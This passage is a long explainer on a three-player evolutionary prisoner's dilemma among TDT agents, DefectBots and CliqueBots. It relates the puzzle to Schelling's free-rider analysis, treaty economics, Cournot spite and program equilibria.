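- TDT agent: 2cp² + c × 2p(1 − p) + d(1 − p)² = 2cp + d(1 − p)²
- DefectBot: d + 2cp²

The TDT agent's advantage is p times [2(c − d) − (2c − d)p]. Setting the bracket to zero gives the balance:

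p = 2(c − d)/(2c − d)

With c = 3 and d = 2, the formula gives 2/4, or one half. Orthonormal also tried payoffs of 201 for cooperating and 200 for defecting. The formula gives 2/202, or 1/101, which means one TDT agent for every hundred DefectBots. With that mix, everyone averages about 200.04 children, barely more than in a population of DefectBots. A population of TDT agents would average 402.

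If the gift is reduced from 201 to 199 and the reward for defecting stays at 200, two TDT agents playing with a DefectBot would leave 199 children each by cooperating and 200 each by defecting, so they defect. Three TDT agents still cooperate, because 398 is more than 200. DefectBots now leave 200 children whoever they meet, while TDT agents leave an average of 200 + 198p². This is more than 200 at every TDT share p, so TDT agents take over the population.

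| Cooperating gives each other player | Defecting gives oneself | Final share of TDT agents | Children per agent at the end | Children per agent if all were TDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 98% | 59.0 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 3.5 | 6 |
| 201 | 200 | 1% | 200.04 | 402 |
| 199 | 200 | 100% | 398 | 398 |

So a 1% cut in the benefit of cooperating raises the final share of TDT agents from 1% to 100% and nearly doubles the number of children everyone ends up with. The takeover doesn't stall, but it is slow because TDT agents now gain only when three of them meet. Starting from 1%, they need more than 5,000 generations to reach half the population.

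The first row shows that free riders aren't always a serious problem. With these payoffs, a DefectBot playing with two TDT agents leaves 61 children, only 1 more than a TDT agent would in its place. But a TDT agent playing with another TDT agent and a DefectBot leaves 30 children, while a DefectBot in its place would leave only 1. The DefectBots never quite disappear, but they make up less than 2% of the population.

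### The smallest paying coalition

The smallest paying coalition is the least number of cooperators who each do better by cooperating together than by all defecting. If k players cooperate and everyone else defects, each of the k receives c children from each of the other k − 1. So k is the smallest number for which

(k − 1)c > d.

In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, k is always 2, so a coalition needs both players to benefit its members, and neither can free ride. In a three-player game with c = 3 and d = 2, k is still 2, so the third player can free ride on a coalition of the other two. With payoffs of 199 and 200, k rises to 3, so the coalition needs all three players and TDT agents win as they do in two-player games.

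The number k comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1973 paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. The paper opens with an ice-hockey player who goes without a helmet because the others do, but would gladly wear one if the league required everybody to. Schelling defined a prisoner's dilemma for any number of people and made k its central feature. When k equals the number of players n, an agreement is worth signing only if everybody signs it. When k is smaller, k players can benefit by cooperating on their own, "though resentful of the free riders", who benefit more.

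The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the philosopher Philip Pettit's related distinction between free riders and "foul-dealers". A free rider shares in the benefits of cooperation without contributing, while a foul-dealer also leaves the cooperators worse off than they would have been if everyone had defected. In Pettit's example, a group agrees to disarm, but one member keeps its weapons and can then subjugate the rest. According to the encyclopedia, the lone defector in a two-player dilemma is always a foul-dealer.

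Under Orthonormal's payoffs, the defector is a free rider. Two cooperators playing with a DefectBot leave 3 children each, more than the 2 they would leave if everyone defected. With payoffs of 199 and 200, the DefectBot would be a foul-dealer. If the other two cooperated, it would leave 598 children and they would leave 199 each, less than the 200 they would leave if everyone defected. TDT agents refuse to cooperate on those terms. They protect themselves well against foul-dealers, the only kind of defector they can meet in a two-player game, but they tolerate free riders.

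#### More than three players

The same reasoning works for any number of players. Suppose that Omega picks n agents, and that a cooperator still gives c children to each of the others. TDT agents cooperate whenever there are at least k of them in the group. To find the balance, imagine the empty seat again:

- If fewer than k − 1 of the other players are TDT agents, everyone defects and the newcomer leaves d children whichever type it is.
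- If exactly k − 1 are TDT agents, a TDT newcomer completes the coalition and leaves (k − 1)c children. A DefectBot leaves d, because the coalition is one short.
- If k or more are TDT agents, they cooperate in any case. A DefectBot leaves d more children than a TDT agent would.

Let A be the probability that exactly k − 1 of the others are TDT agents, and B the probability that at least k of them are. The two types do equally well when

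[(k − 1)c − d] × A = d × B.

If k = n, then B is zero because there are only n − 1 other players, so TDT agents are ahead at every share. If k is less than n, there is a single mixed balance, and the population settles there.

With c = 3 and d = 2, k remains 2 however large the group is. Every additional player is another possible free rider, and the TDT agents do worse and worse:

| Players in each group | Final share of TDT agents | Children per agent at the balance | Children per agent if all were TDT |
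|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 3.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 30% | 3.4 | 9 |
| 5 | 22% | 3.4 | 12 |
| 10 | 9% | 3.3 | 27 |

In groups of ten, cooperation could give everyone 27 children, but the population settles at 3.3 each.

Larger groups aren't always worse. Schelling pointed out that k can depend on n in different ways. If some shipowners club together to pay for a lighthouse, the number they need doesn't depend on how many other ships use the light. Orthonormal's game works like this, because a cooperator gives just as much to each player when there are more players. Schelling also describes a harbour that clogs when it has more than 40 vessels in it, where some owners agree to operate only a third of the time. If there are 100 owners, 90 of them can keep the harbour clear, because they have 30 vessels out at once and the 10 free riders bring the total to 40. If there are 120 owners, all of them have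 to take part to keep the total down to 40. The larger group has no room for a free rider, so agents like TDT would do better in it. Their difficulty comes from k being less than n, which can't happen in a pair.

### Agreements that people are free to stay out of

Economists know this problem from the study of treaties and public goods. The Coase theorem states that people who can make enforceable agreements without cost will reach an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Dixit and Olson (1997) objected in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that when agreements are voluntary, people first decide separately whether to join the negotiations, and only those who join bargain. In their model of a public good, the results ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. Even tiny costs of taking part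 destroyed the efficient outcome, and restoring it required a kind of coercion.

TDT agents are in much the same position. By reading each other's code, they get, in effect, an effortless and perfectly enforced agreement among themselves, but they have no way to make a DefectBot join it.

The resemblance extends to the equations. *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment* (Hong and Karp, 2012) analyses a standard model of a climate treaty that is closely related to Dixit and Olson's. Each country first decides whether to join. The members then cut their emissions only if that is best for them as a group. A country that cuts gives 1 unit of benefit to every country, including itself, at a cost of more than 1. Countries outside the treaty never cut.

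Suppose the cost of cutting is 3.2 units per member. With three members, each would gain 3 and pay 3.2, so the treaty doesn't require them to cut. With four, each gains 4 and pays 3.2, so they cut. None of the four leaves, because the other three would then stop cutting and the country that left would lose its net benefit of 0.8. A fifth country stays out because it gets 4 units without paying, whereas joining would leave it with 5 minus 3.2, or 1.8. The treaty therefore has exactly four members, however many countries there are.

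This tells us how many countries join but not which ones. Hong and Karp therefore also consider the case where every country joins with the same probability. That probability has to make joining and staying out equally attractive. A country gains by joining when exactly k − 1 others join, because it then brings the treaty into effect, and loses by joining when k or more others do. This condition is the TDT agents' balance equation in different units. If you divide orthonormal's payoffs by 3, a cooperator gives each other player 1 unit and loses two thirds of a unit, which corresponds to a treaty with a cost of 1⅔. With three countries, each would join with probability one half.

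Hong and Karp's countries choose whether to join, whereas an agent in Omega's population inherits its type and can't change it. The numbers are still the same because a country mixes between two options only if both leave it equally well off, and a population stays mixed only if agents of both types have equally many children.

Economists had also found that a larger benefit from cooperation can make things worse. In the simple treaty model, lowering the cost from 3.2 to 1.5 increases the possible gains but shrinks the treaty from four members to two. With 20 countries, the larger treaty achieves 20% of the possible gains and the smaller one 10%. Hong and Karp describe this as the pessimistic consensus of their field. When cooperating becomes more attractive, fewer cooperators are needed, so more players can safely stay out. TDT agents do better with a gift of 199 than with 201 for the same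 reason. But Hong and Karp also find that when countries join at random and the cost is close enough to 1, nearly all of them join. The same effect occurs in the population where cooperating gives 30 children and defecting gives 1.

Paltseva and Ellingsen describe a similar contrast between pairs and larger groups in *Confining the Coase Theorem*. In their model of negotiation, two players reach an efficient outcome in every "consistent" equilibrium. With more than two players and voluntary participation, in some cases they never do, because some players stay out to free-ride on an agreement among the others.

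Under some rules, however, a player can gain by holding out even when there are only two players. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011), gives an example in which two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the gain, each family is 8 better off. If one family instead refuses to take part and asks for access once the cable is in place, the other buys the poor cable and sells access for 10. The family that held out gains 10, and the buyer gains only 5. Holding out works because one family's purchase can serve both, so the smallest coalition that can profit is a single family. A two-player prisoner's dilemma leaves no room for this because neither player gains by cooperating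 alone.

The island example also shows that the power to exclude people isn't always enough. Once the cable exists, its owner does better by selling access than by refusing it, and the other family knows that.

People seem less tempted to stay out than the theory predicts. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment with Dixit and Olson's game. The results were not fully efficient, but they were more efficient than the model predicted.

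### CliqueBots take over

In the three-player game, a CliqueBot cooperates only if both other players are CliqueBots. CliqueBots did no better than TDT agents in two-player games, where the more numerous type won. With three players, CliqueBots beat TDT agents whatever their starting share.

Let x be the share of DefectBots, y the share of TDT agents and z the share of CliqueBots. A CliqueBot leaves 6 children when it meets two of its own kind. When it meets two TDT agents it defects while they cooperate, so it leaves 8. In every other trio it leaves 2. To a TDT agent, a CliqueBot is just another player that will defect, so TDT agents cooperate exactly when they did before. The three fertilities are:

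- DefectBot: 2 + 6y²
- TDT agent: 2 + 2y + 2y²
- CliqueBot: 2 + 6y² + 4z²

CliqueBots outscore DefectBots by 4z², which is positive whenever there are any CliqueBots. The two types exploit TDT agents equally well, but CliqueBots also cooperate with each other.

If there are no DefectBots, then z = 1 − y and CliqueBots are ahead of TDT agents by 8y² − 10y + 4. This lead is smallest, at 0.875, when TDT agents are five eighths of the population. CliqueBots do well by free riding when they are rare and by cooperating with each other when they are common, at which point the few remaining TDT agents seldom have a partner. If CliqueBots start at 1% of a population of TDT agents, they pass 50% in 20 generations and reach 99% in another 7.

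TDT agents do better than CliqueBots only when there are plenty of DefectBots. The condition is

z² < y/2 − y².

With y on the horizontal axis and z on the vertical, this region is a half-circle of radius one quarter, centred on the point where 25% of the population are TDT agents and none are CliqueBots. CliqueBots never make up more than a quarter of the population inside it. The region covers about a fifth of all possible mixtures of the three types, though Orthonormal's answer key calls it tiny.

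| DefectBots | TDT agents | CliqueBots | DefectBot fertility | TDT fertility | CliqueBot fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.54 | 2.78 | 2.58 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.96 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 2.96 | 3.12 | 3.60 |
| 0% | 20% | 80% | – | 2.48 | 4.80 |

TDT agents do best in the first row for the same reason that they spread among DefectBots. A CliqueBot there meets two other CliqueBots in only one game in a hundred, so it behaves almost exactly like a DefectBot.

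This can't last, because TDT agents lose their advantage over defectors as they approach half the population. Meanwhile, CliqueBots keep replacing DefectBots, because CliqueBots do better than DefectBots at every mix. The half of the population that free-rides on the TDT agents gradually changes from DefectBots to CliqueBots, which also cooperate among themselves. In the second row, CliqueBots have caught up with TDT agents. After that CliqueBots do better, and the shares don't return to the region where TDT agents had the advantage. As the DefectBots dwindle, the population is left with CliqueBots and TDT agents, and CliqueBots always beat TDT agents when only those two remain.

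CliqueBots can take a long time to spread. If TDT agents are half the population, DefectBots 49% and CliqueBots 1%, a CliqueBot faces two other CliqueBots in only one game in ten thousand, and CliqueBots need more than 4,000 generations to grow from 1% to 20%. Every agent that plays leaves at least 2 children, so CliqueBots can't die out in the meantime, and the number of TDT agents never falls. TDT agents lose only in that their share of the growing population shrinks towards zero.

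A commenter on the post suggested that CooperateBots would save the TDT agents. Two TDT agents and a CooperateBot all cooperate and leave 6 children each, whereas two CliqueBots playing with a CooperateBot defect and leave only 5 each. But another commenter pointed out that the CooperateBots would die out first, followed by the TDT agents. A CooperateBot always leaves 2 fewer children than a DefectBot would in its place, so the TDT agents soon lose its help, and CliqueBots then win whatever mix of players remains.

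TDT agents do better when the CliqueBots come in several versions. Suppose there are ten equally common versions, each of which cooperates only when all three players are its own version. As long as the versions stay equally common and there are no DefectBots, TDT agents have more children than the CliqueBots at any share between about 2% and 49%. But the versions won't stay equally common, because any version that becomes slightly more common than the rest cooperates more often and grows faster, until it is in the position of a single large clique.

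The CliqueBots' success also depends on k being less than n. With payoffs of 199 and 200, TDT agents cooperate only when all three players are TDT agents. TDT agents then leave 200 + 198y² children, CliqueBots leave 200 + 198z², and the more numerous type wins, as in two-player games.

When k is 2, a CliqueBot behaves as if k were 3. Schelling noted that a coalition might force outsiders to join by threatening to break up, and CliqueBots in effect make that threat and carry it out every time. A DefectBot can't respond to the threat, but it loses the children it would have had. When two CliqueBots meet an outsider that defects, all three players leave 2 children. If the two had cooperated, they would have left 3 each and the outsider 8. Each CliqueBot therefore gives up 1 child, and the outsider loses 6. This helps a type that is competing for a share of the population, but hurts an agent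 that wants only as many children of its own as possible. Orthonormal explained the paradox by saying that this goal had handicapped the TDT agents.

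## What the losing agents were told to maximise

Six days after posing the paradox, orthonormal resolved it in *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011). The contest had judged TDT agents by how their kind fared over many generations, but each agent cared only about its immediate children. The agents chose well by that goal, because tolerating a free rider gave each of them one more child. But it left their descendants worse off, since they had to play with the free rider's offspring.

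A footnote adds that the puzzle arises only when the reward is children. If Omega hands out utility instead, meaning units of whatever the agents want, the mix of agents stays the same however anyone plays. Cooperating in a mixed trio then earns 3 units and refusing earns 2 in every game, so the best choice for one game is also the best in the long run.

The title refers to a dispute in ethics over consequentialism, the view that we should choose actions by their consequences. Critics often object that it recommends acts that would be disastrous as a general practice. In an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, a surgeon could secretly kill a healthy traveller and use the organs to save five patients. Orthonormal replies that such objections assume an agent who looks only at immediate consequences or who follows CDT. A TDT surgeon would consider that if such surgeons killed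 travellers, other people could work this out and would stay away from hospitals. Some readers answered that one can stipulate in Thomson's case that nobody ever suspects.

### Counting distant descendants

Suppose each TDT agent wants as many descendants as possible many generations from now. Orthonormal says it will then cooperate only when both other players are TDT agents. If p is the TDT share of the population, TDT agents average 2 + 4p² children and DefectBots average 2, so TDT agents are ahead at every share. As they take over, they approach 6 children each, compared with 3.5 in the even balance with DefectBots.

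The gain appears after a few generations. The table shows how many descendants each original TDT agent has in each generation, starting from a population that is half TDT agents and half DefectBots.

| Generation | Descendants if TDT agents tolerate free riders | Descendants if they refuse | TDT share if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 60% |
| 2 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 72% |
| 3 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 84% |
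| 4 | 150 | 203 | 93% |
| 5 | 525 | 1,104 | 97% |

Refusing is the worse policy for three generations and a much better one after that. This is why orthonormal calls the rule right only "in a heuristic sense". The rule fails if the agents suspect Omega will stop soon, or if they care much more about early descendants than late ones.

It also fails when TDT agents are rare. If two TDT agents cooperate beside a DefectBot, together they have 2 more children than if they had refused, and the DefectBot has 6 more, so a quarter of the extra children are TDT agents. As long as TDT agents make up less than a quarter of each new generation, tolerating free riders raises their share as well as their numbers. Starting from 1% of the population, TDT agents that always refused would need more than 2,500 generations to reach half. If they tolerated free riders until they reached a quarter and refused from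 then on, they would need about 120. Agents that plan many generations ahead should therefore tolerate free riders at first, provided they know roughly how common they are.

When the opponents are CliqueBots, orthonormal claims only that far-sighted TDT agents get "at least a fair fight". Each type cooperates only with its own kind. If y is the share of TDT agents and z the share of CliqueBots, they average 2 + 4y² and 2 + 4z² children respectively, so the more common type wins. TDT agents can't improve on this when they are the minority, because nothing they do will make a CliqueBot cooperate with them.

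The words "at least" refer to populations with more types. A TDT agent can cooperate with agents that follow other decision theories, while CliqueBots cooperate only with each other. In a population of 30% TDT agents, 30% UDT agents who cooperate with them, and 40% CliqueBots, the two allied types average 2 + 4 × 0.6² = 3.44 children. CliqueBots average 2.64, even though they are the largest single type.

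### Children and shares of the population

One commenter thought that the agents' short-sightedness was only half of the problem. The contest scores each type of agent by its share of the population, but the agents try to maximise their number of children. An agent could therefore lose however far ahead it planned, if the plan that gave it the most descendants also left its type outnumbered.

In a version that ends after three generations, TDT agents again start as half the population and adopt one rule for each generation. They get the most descendants by refusing free riders for two generations and tolerating them in the last, when there are no later generations to protect. Each original TDT agent then has 46 descendants, and TDT agents end up as 69% of the population. If they had also refused in the last generation, they would have had 42 descendants each but made up 84% of the population.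 An agent that maximises its number of descendants would therefore choose the plan that does worse when judged by population share.

The commenter's remedy was to have each agent maximise the proportion of its own copies in the next generation. In orthonormal's game, agents who do this eventually drive out the DefectBots, and so do agents who count distant descendants. But the commenter's diagnosis is more general, because any mismatch between an agent's goal and the contest's score, including short-sightedness, can make the agent lose.

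Other readers denied that the TDT agents had lost anything. One argued that counting the DefectBots' children against the TDT agents turns the game into a zero-sum contest, which the agents were not playing. Another responded to the complaint that the agents would have had more descendants as CliqueBots by saying that they would also have made more paperclips as paperclip maximisers. Neither change would have helped the agents achieve their own goals.

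### Whom an agent will meet

Another objection is that the agents may not have chosen well even by their own short-sighted goal. The commenter Douglas Knight found a gap in the first exercise, which asks readers to prove when a TDT agent cooperates. In the post as written, Omega adds each trio's children to the population before picking the next trio, so an agent still waiting for its turn may meet children from earlier games. If TDT agents tolerate free riders, more of those children will be DefectBots. Even an agent that cares only about its own children therefore has some reason to want TDT agents not to tolerate free riders.

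Knight tried a rough calculation with a single DefectBot among TDT agents. If the TDT agents cooperate with it, it has 8 children, and the DefectBot and its children will play nine games in total. If the TDT agents refuse, it has 2 children, and the total is three games. Knight considered his assumptions ridiculous and thought that agents who value every child equally would probably still cooperate. His point was that the answer depends on the starting population and on how much the agent values each extra child, both of which the exercise ignores.

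He also described a variant in which TDT agents would defect even among themselves. Defecting always produces one copy, while cooperating in the Nth game produces N copies. When everyone cooperates, the population grows so fast that an agent may never get its turn. Agents who dislike risk enough would rather defect and be sure of one copy.

Orthonormal conceded that the simple calculation wasn't sufficient and added a note to the answer key. He compared the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a driver finds you stranded in the desert and takes you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him on arrival. Whether you would pay affects whether you get the lift, just as the TDT agents' rule affects which trios they end up in.

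He still wasn't sure that a TDT agent would refuse. Once Omega has picked an agent, the agent knows who its companions are and will never play again. Refusing leaves it with one fewer child and helps only agents who play later. This resembles the coin toss in which Omega asks for $100 after the coin has landed heads. A UDT agent pays, but orthonormal thought that a TDT agent would not. Knight's objection is therefore stronger for UDT agents than for TDT agents.

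The gap closes if everybody in a generation plays before any children join in, as in the calculations for three players. But Knight pointed out that the agents then have no interest in what happens after the first generation, even though the contest is entirely about later generations.

### Sparing the CooperateBots

Far-sighted TDT agents have one advantage over CliqueBots that orthonormal missed at first, and he credited the example to a commenter called Jack. In a game with a CooperateBot, two TDT agents each have one more child if they cooperate than if they defect, as CliqueBots would. Far-sighted TDT agents can safely cooperate because CooperateBots lose to every other type and pose no threat in the long run.

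This help didn't stop the short-sighted TDT agents from losing, but far-sighted agents don't let CliqueBots exploit them. Once the CooperateBots are nearly gone, whichever of the other two types is more numerous wins, so a small early gain can decide the contest.

Suppose there are no DefectBots, and let t, q and c be the shares of TDT agents, CliqueBots and CooperateBots. If TDT agents also cooperate when their companions are a TDT agent and a CooperateBot, their lead over CliqueBots is

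4(t² − q²) + 2tc.

The last term is the help they get from CooperateBots. If the population starts with 24% TDT agents, 26% CliqueBots and 50% CooperateBots, the TDT agents overtake the CliqueBots in the third generation and go on to win. Jack was right that some mixtures favour TDT agents, but the advantage is small. If the population instead starts with 23% TDT agents, 27% CliqueBots and 50% CooperateBots, the CooperateBots dwindle too soon and the CliqueBots win.

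### Firms that beat their rivals by earning less

Economists have argued over a similar mismatch in markets. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that natural selection doesn't always favour firms that maximise profit. Milton Friedman and others had held that it does, a claim that *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* examines. A firm with market power, meaning that its own output affects the price, can sometimes lower its own profit in a way that lowers its competitors' profits even more. Biologists call this kind of behaviour spite. It makes the firm less likely to survive than it would otherwise have been, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

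Take two firms that make the same product for $10 a unit. Each unit sells for 130 − Q dollars, where Q is their total output. When each firm maximises its own profit, each makes 40 units, the price is $50, and each earns 40 × $40 = $1,600. If one firm raises its output to 60, the price falls to $30. That firm then earns 60 × $20 = $1,200, while its rival earns 40 × $20 = $800.

| | Rival makes 40 | Rival makes 60 |
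|---|---|---|
| You make 40 | $1,600 each | $800 for you, $1,200 for the rival |
| You make 60 | $1,200 for you, $800 for the rival | $0 each |

A firm earns more by making 40 units than 60, whether its rival makes 40 or 60, but a firm that makes 60 never earns less than its rival. If the rival makes q units, each unit earns a profit of 60 − q dollars and the firm sells 60 − q more units than the rival, so its lead is (60 − q)² dollars, which is never negative. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, prove that only one output guarantees a firm won't fall behind. They imagine a company that owns both plants and gives a bonus to whichever manager earns the higher profit. Both managers make 60 units, and the company earns nothing. If it had instead given each manager a share of their own plant's profit, each plant would have earned $1,600.

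A profit maximiser can respond to a spiteful rival by cutting its own output. Against a rival that makes 60 units, its best choice is to make 30, which raises the price to $40. It then earns $900 and the rival earns $1,800. In *Mixed motives in a Cournot game*, Riechmann (2006) analyses such mixed markets with costs that rise as firms produce more, and also finds that the firm trying to beat the other earns more than the firm trying to maximise profit. Yet the profit maximiser would only hurt itself by copying its rival. In the example, copying would cut its profit from $900 to zero. A short-sighted TDT agent that tolerates a free rider is in much the same position.

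Riechmann also finds that a firm trying to finish ahead of a single rival has one best output whatever the rival does, but with three or more firms, its best output depends on what the others produce.

Whether spite succeeds depends on how selection works. If firms in a large population meet in random pairs, and a fraction x are profit maximisers making 40 units while the rest are spiteful firms making 60, the profit maximisers earn 800 + 800x dollars on average and the spiteful firms earn 1,200x. The profit maximisers earn more whatever the value of x, so if firms multiply in proportion to their own profits, the spiteful firms disappear. But if a firm's growth depends on how much more it earns than the firm it meets, the spiteful firms take over, because they earn $400 more than every profit maximiser they meet. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes both rules.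 The first is the standard one in evolutionary game theory, and it rules out spite. Schaffer's result belongs with the second, because he considers a small number of competitors. As *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) explains, the strategies he identifies as stable in a two-player game are the equilibria of a game in which each player's score is its own payoff minus its opponent's.

An agent's success in Omega's population depends on its own children, so the first rule applies. Far-sighted TDT agents can still spread by refusing free riders. Their decisions are logically dependent, so they all refuse wherever a DefectBot meets two of them. This gives them an influence over the whole population that a single small firm doesn't have over its market.

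### When selection acts on goals

So far the agents' goals have been fixed. Economists also study populations in which the goals evolve. In these models, an agent's preferences determine how it plays, while a separate set of payoffs determines how many offspring it has.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya applied this approach to two-player games in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When players can't see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game with payoffs measured in offspring, so everyone defects in a prisoner's dilemma. When they can, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the population could not have more offspring by playing differently. Mutual defection is then unstable, because newcomers who recognise one another can cooperate among themselves, defect against everyone else, and have more offspring than the defectors around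 them. TDT agents spread among DefectBots in pairs for the same reason.

This result weakens with more players. *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations in Multi-player Games* (Tu and Juang, 2018) examines strict equilibria, in which any player who changes its move while the others keep theirs does worse. In a two-player game, a strict equilibrium that is efficient enough survives even if several new kinds of preference appear at once. In a larger game it may not, because a group of newcomers can change their moves together and the remaining players may be unable to punish them.

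The same approach suggests that if the TDT agents' goals could vary and there were no DefectBots around, the longer-term goal would spread without Omega having to instruct anyone. Suppose that some of the agents count only their children, while others count distant descendants and cooperate only with agents who share that goal. The short-sighted agents would treat a far-sighted one as another DefectBot and let it free-ride. This is the same contest as the one between short-sighted TDT agents and CliqueBots, so the far-sighted agents would take over from any starting share.

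Biologists often start from behaviour instead. According to *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, a review of this research, they ask whether individuals that follow a stable strategy act as if they were maximising some goal. CliqueBots have no goals, but they come close to acting this way because their rule is much like the one an agent would choose if it wanted its own type to fill the population.

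### When the goal and the score are the same

Orthonormal's resolution explains why TDT agents lose ground over the generations, and Knight's correction changes the details but leaves the mismatch between what the agents pursue and what the contest measures. Neither helps when the two are the same. Suppose again that Omega hands out utility, with a population of 90% TDT agents and 10% DefectBots. A TDT agent averages 5.42 units per game and a DefectBot averages 6.86. Looking further ahead won't close the gap, since the mix never changes and the TDT agents are already choosing what gives them the most utility. A causal agent hidden among timeless agents can therefore still get more utility than they do, even when utility is what they all want.

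## What programs can achieve in larger groups

TDT agents declined in groups of three because they kept cooperating when the group included a defector. A better-designed program might avoid this, but no program can win in every population. Two rival kinds of CliqueBot show this, as they do in pairs, because no program can be an exact copy of both. In a population made up almost entirely of one kind, with payoffs of 3 and 2, each member of that kind leaves nearly 6 children, while a newcomer with any other code leaves about 2.

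In a population of CliqueBots, the best program to enter is another copy of the same kind. The commenter who pointed out the problem of rival CliqueBots also described LargeNumberRewarder, an opponent against which no program is best. It picks a random whole number, finds the largest whole number in its opponent's code, and cooperates only if the opponent's number is larger. Suppose its random number is the number of coin tosses it takes to get heads. In a two-player game with the same payoffs, an opponent that defects and has M as its largest number leaves 5 − 3/2^(M−1) children on average, which is 2 for M = 1, 3.5 for M = 2 and 4.99 for M = 10. The average rises with M but never reaches 5, so a defecting program can always do better by including a larger number.

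Another reader objected that LargeNumberRewarders would soon die out, since they sometimes cooperate with DefectBots and get nothing in return. But the original suggestion included a hybrid of LargeNumberRewarder and CliqueBot that rewards large numbers only in programs otherwise like itself. Outsiders can't invade a population of these hybrids, and the number in its members' code keeps rising from generation to generation.

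These opponents are contrived, but they show that "winning" can't mean doing best against every possible group. A programmer can still hope for a set of programs that nobody has a reason to abandon.

### Punishing a single deviator

Tennenholtz proved that such sets exist for any number of players. His construction starts from an agreed move for each player. Every programmer submits the same text, which works as follows:

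1. Compare every other player's program with this one.
2. If player i's program differs, make the move that helps to hold player i to the lowest payoff the others can force on it.
3. If all the programs match, make the agreed move.

In orthonormal's game, this program is a CliqueBot when the agreed move is cooperation. A programmer who submits anything else faces two defectors and gets at most 2 instead of 6. Three TDT agents are not an equilibrium in this sense, because a programmer who replaces one of them with a DefectBot gets 8.

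Some games require more selective punishment. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a three-player example. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives every player 3 units, or defect, which gives the defector 8 units and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 units from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6 units.

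| Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 1 | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | does nothing | 6 |
| defects | cooperates | does nothing | 11 |
| defects | defects | does nothing | 8 |
| defects | defects | takes 3 from player 2 | 5 |

Player 3 alone can't deter player 2, because player 2 would still get 8. Player 1 has to take 3 units from player 2 as well. Tennenholtz's program does this, since each copy can check which player's text is different.

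Game theorists call his general result a "folk theorem", after a family of results about what repeated play can sustain. As with two players, each player must get at least as much as the others could hold it down to. With three players, some outcomes that meet this condition are not successes for cooperation. In orthonormal's game, the others can hold a player down to 2. If two players cooperate and the third defects, they get 3, 3 and 8, all above 2. Three programmers could therefore submit a text that names player 3 as a permanent free rider, and none of them could gain by changing it. If player 1 stopped cooperating, player 2 would stop too, and player 1 would get 2 instead of 3.

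Steady free riding can be an equilibrium with three players, but not with two. In the two-player game, a player who always cooperated with a defector would get 0, and could get 2 by defecting.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the programmers should choose. Each prefers a text in which they free ride and someone else cooperates. If they submit three different texts, every program detects a mismatch and they all get 2, so they have to agree on one exact text beforehand.

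### Groups that deviate together

Tennenholtz's program deals with one deviator at a time. In the game where player 1 can take 3 units from another player, players 2 and 3 can defeat it by changing their programs together. Player 1's copy checks player 2 first, finds a mismatch, and moves 3 units from player 2 to player 3. If player 2's new program always defects and player 3's defects 20% of the time, player 2 averages 7.4 and player 3 averages 7, up from 6 each.

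The game theorist Robert Aumann defined a stricter standard in 1959. In a "strong equilibrium", no group of players can all benefit by changing their moves together. Mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma is not a strong equilibrium, because the two players could switch to cooperation together. Three CliqueBots are a strong equilibrium in orthonormal's game. If two programmers submit something else, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the two can't both get more than 3. Three DefectBots are not, because two programmers could switch to programs that cooperate with each other and get 3 each instead of 2.

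According to LaVictoire and colleagues, *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) gives a way to make cooperation in many-player dilemmas safe from groups of defectors. It uses a mediator, a reliable party that offers to play on behalf of anyone who asks. The mediator announces in advance what it will do for each possible set of clients, but it can't force anyone to use it.

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, describe the offer as a contract that players may sign. Two possible contracts for orthonormal's game correspond to the rules that CliqueBots and TDT agents follow:

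| The mediator cooperates for its clients if | All three sign | One player stays out and defects |
|---|---|---|
| all three sign | 6 each | 2 each |
| at least two sign | 6 each | 3 for each signer, 8 for the outsider |

Signing is a strong equilibrium under the first contract, but under the second, each player would rather stay out while the other two sign. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz had shown earlier that a mediator who sees the outsiders' moves can also create a strong equilibrium in a broad class of games. In these games, all players have the same options, and players who choose the same option get the same payoff. The equilibrium the mediator creates gives the worst-off player as much as possible.

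They then ask for a stronger condition, that signing should be the best choice for every group, whatever the players outside the group do. A mediator can achieve this in a two-player prisoner's dilemma by cooperating if both players sign and defecting if only one does, but no contract with fixed moves can achieve it in orthonormal's game. Suppose one player stays out and defects. The two signers could get 3 each by cooperating without the mediator, so the mediator has to cooperate for both of them. (If it cooperated for only one, that player would get nothing and do better by leaving.) The outsider then gets 8. To make signing at least as attractive as staying out, the contract would have to give each of three signers 8, but three cooperators produce only 18 in total.

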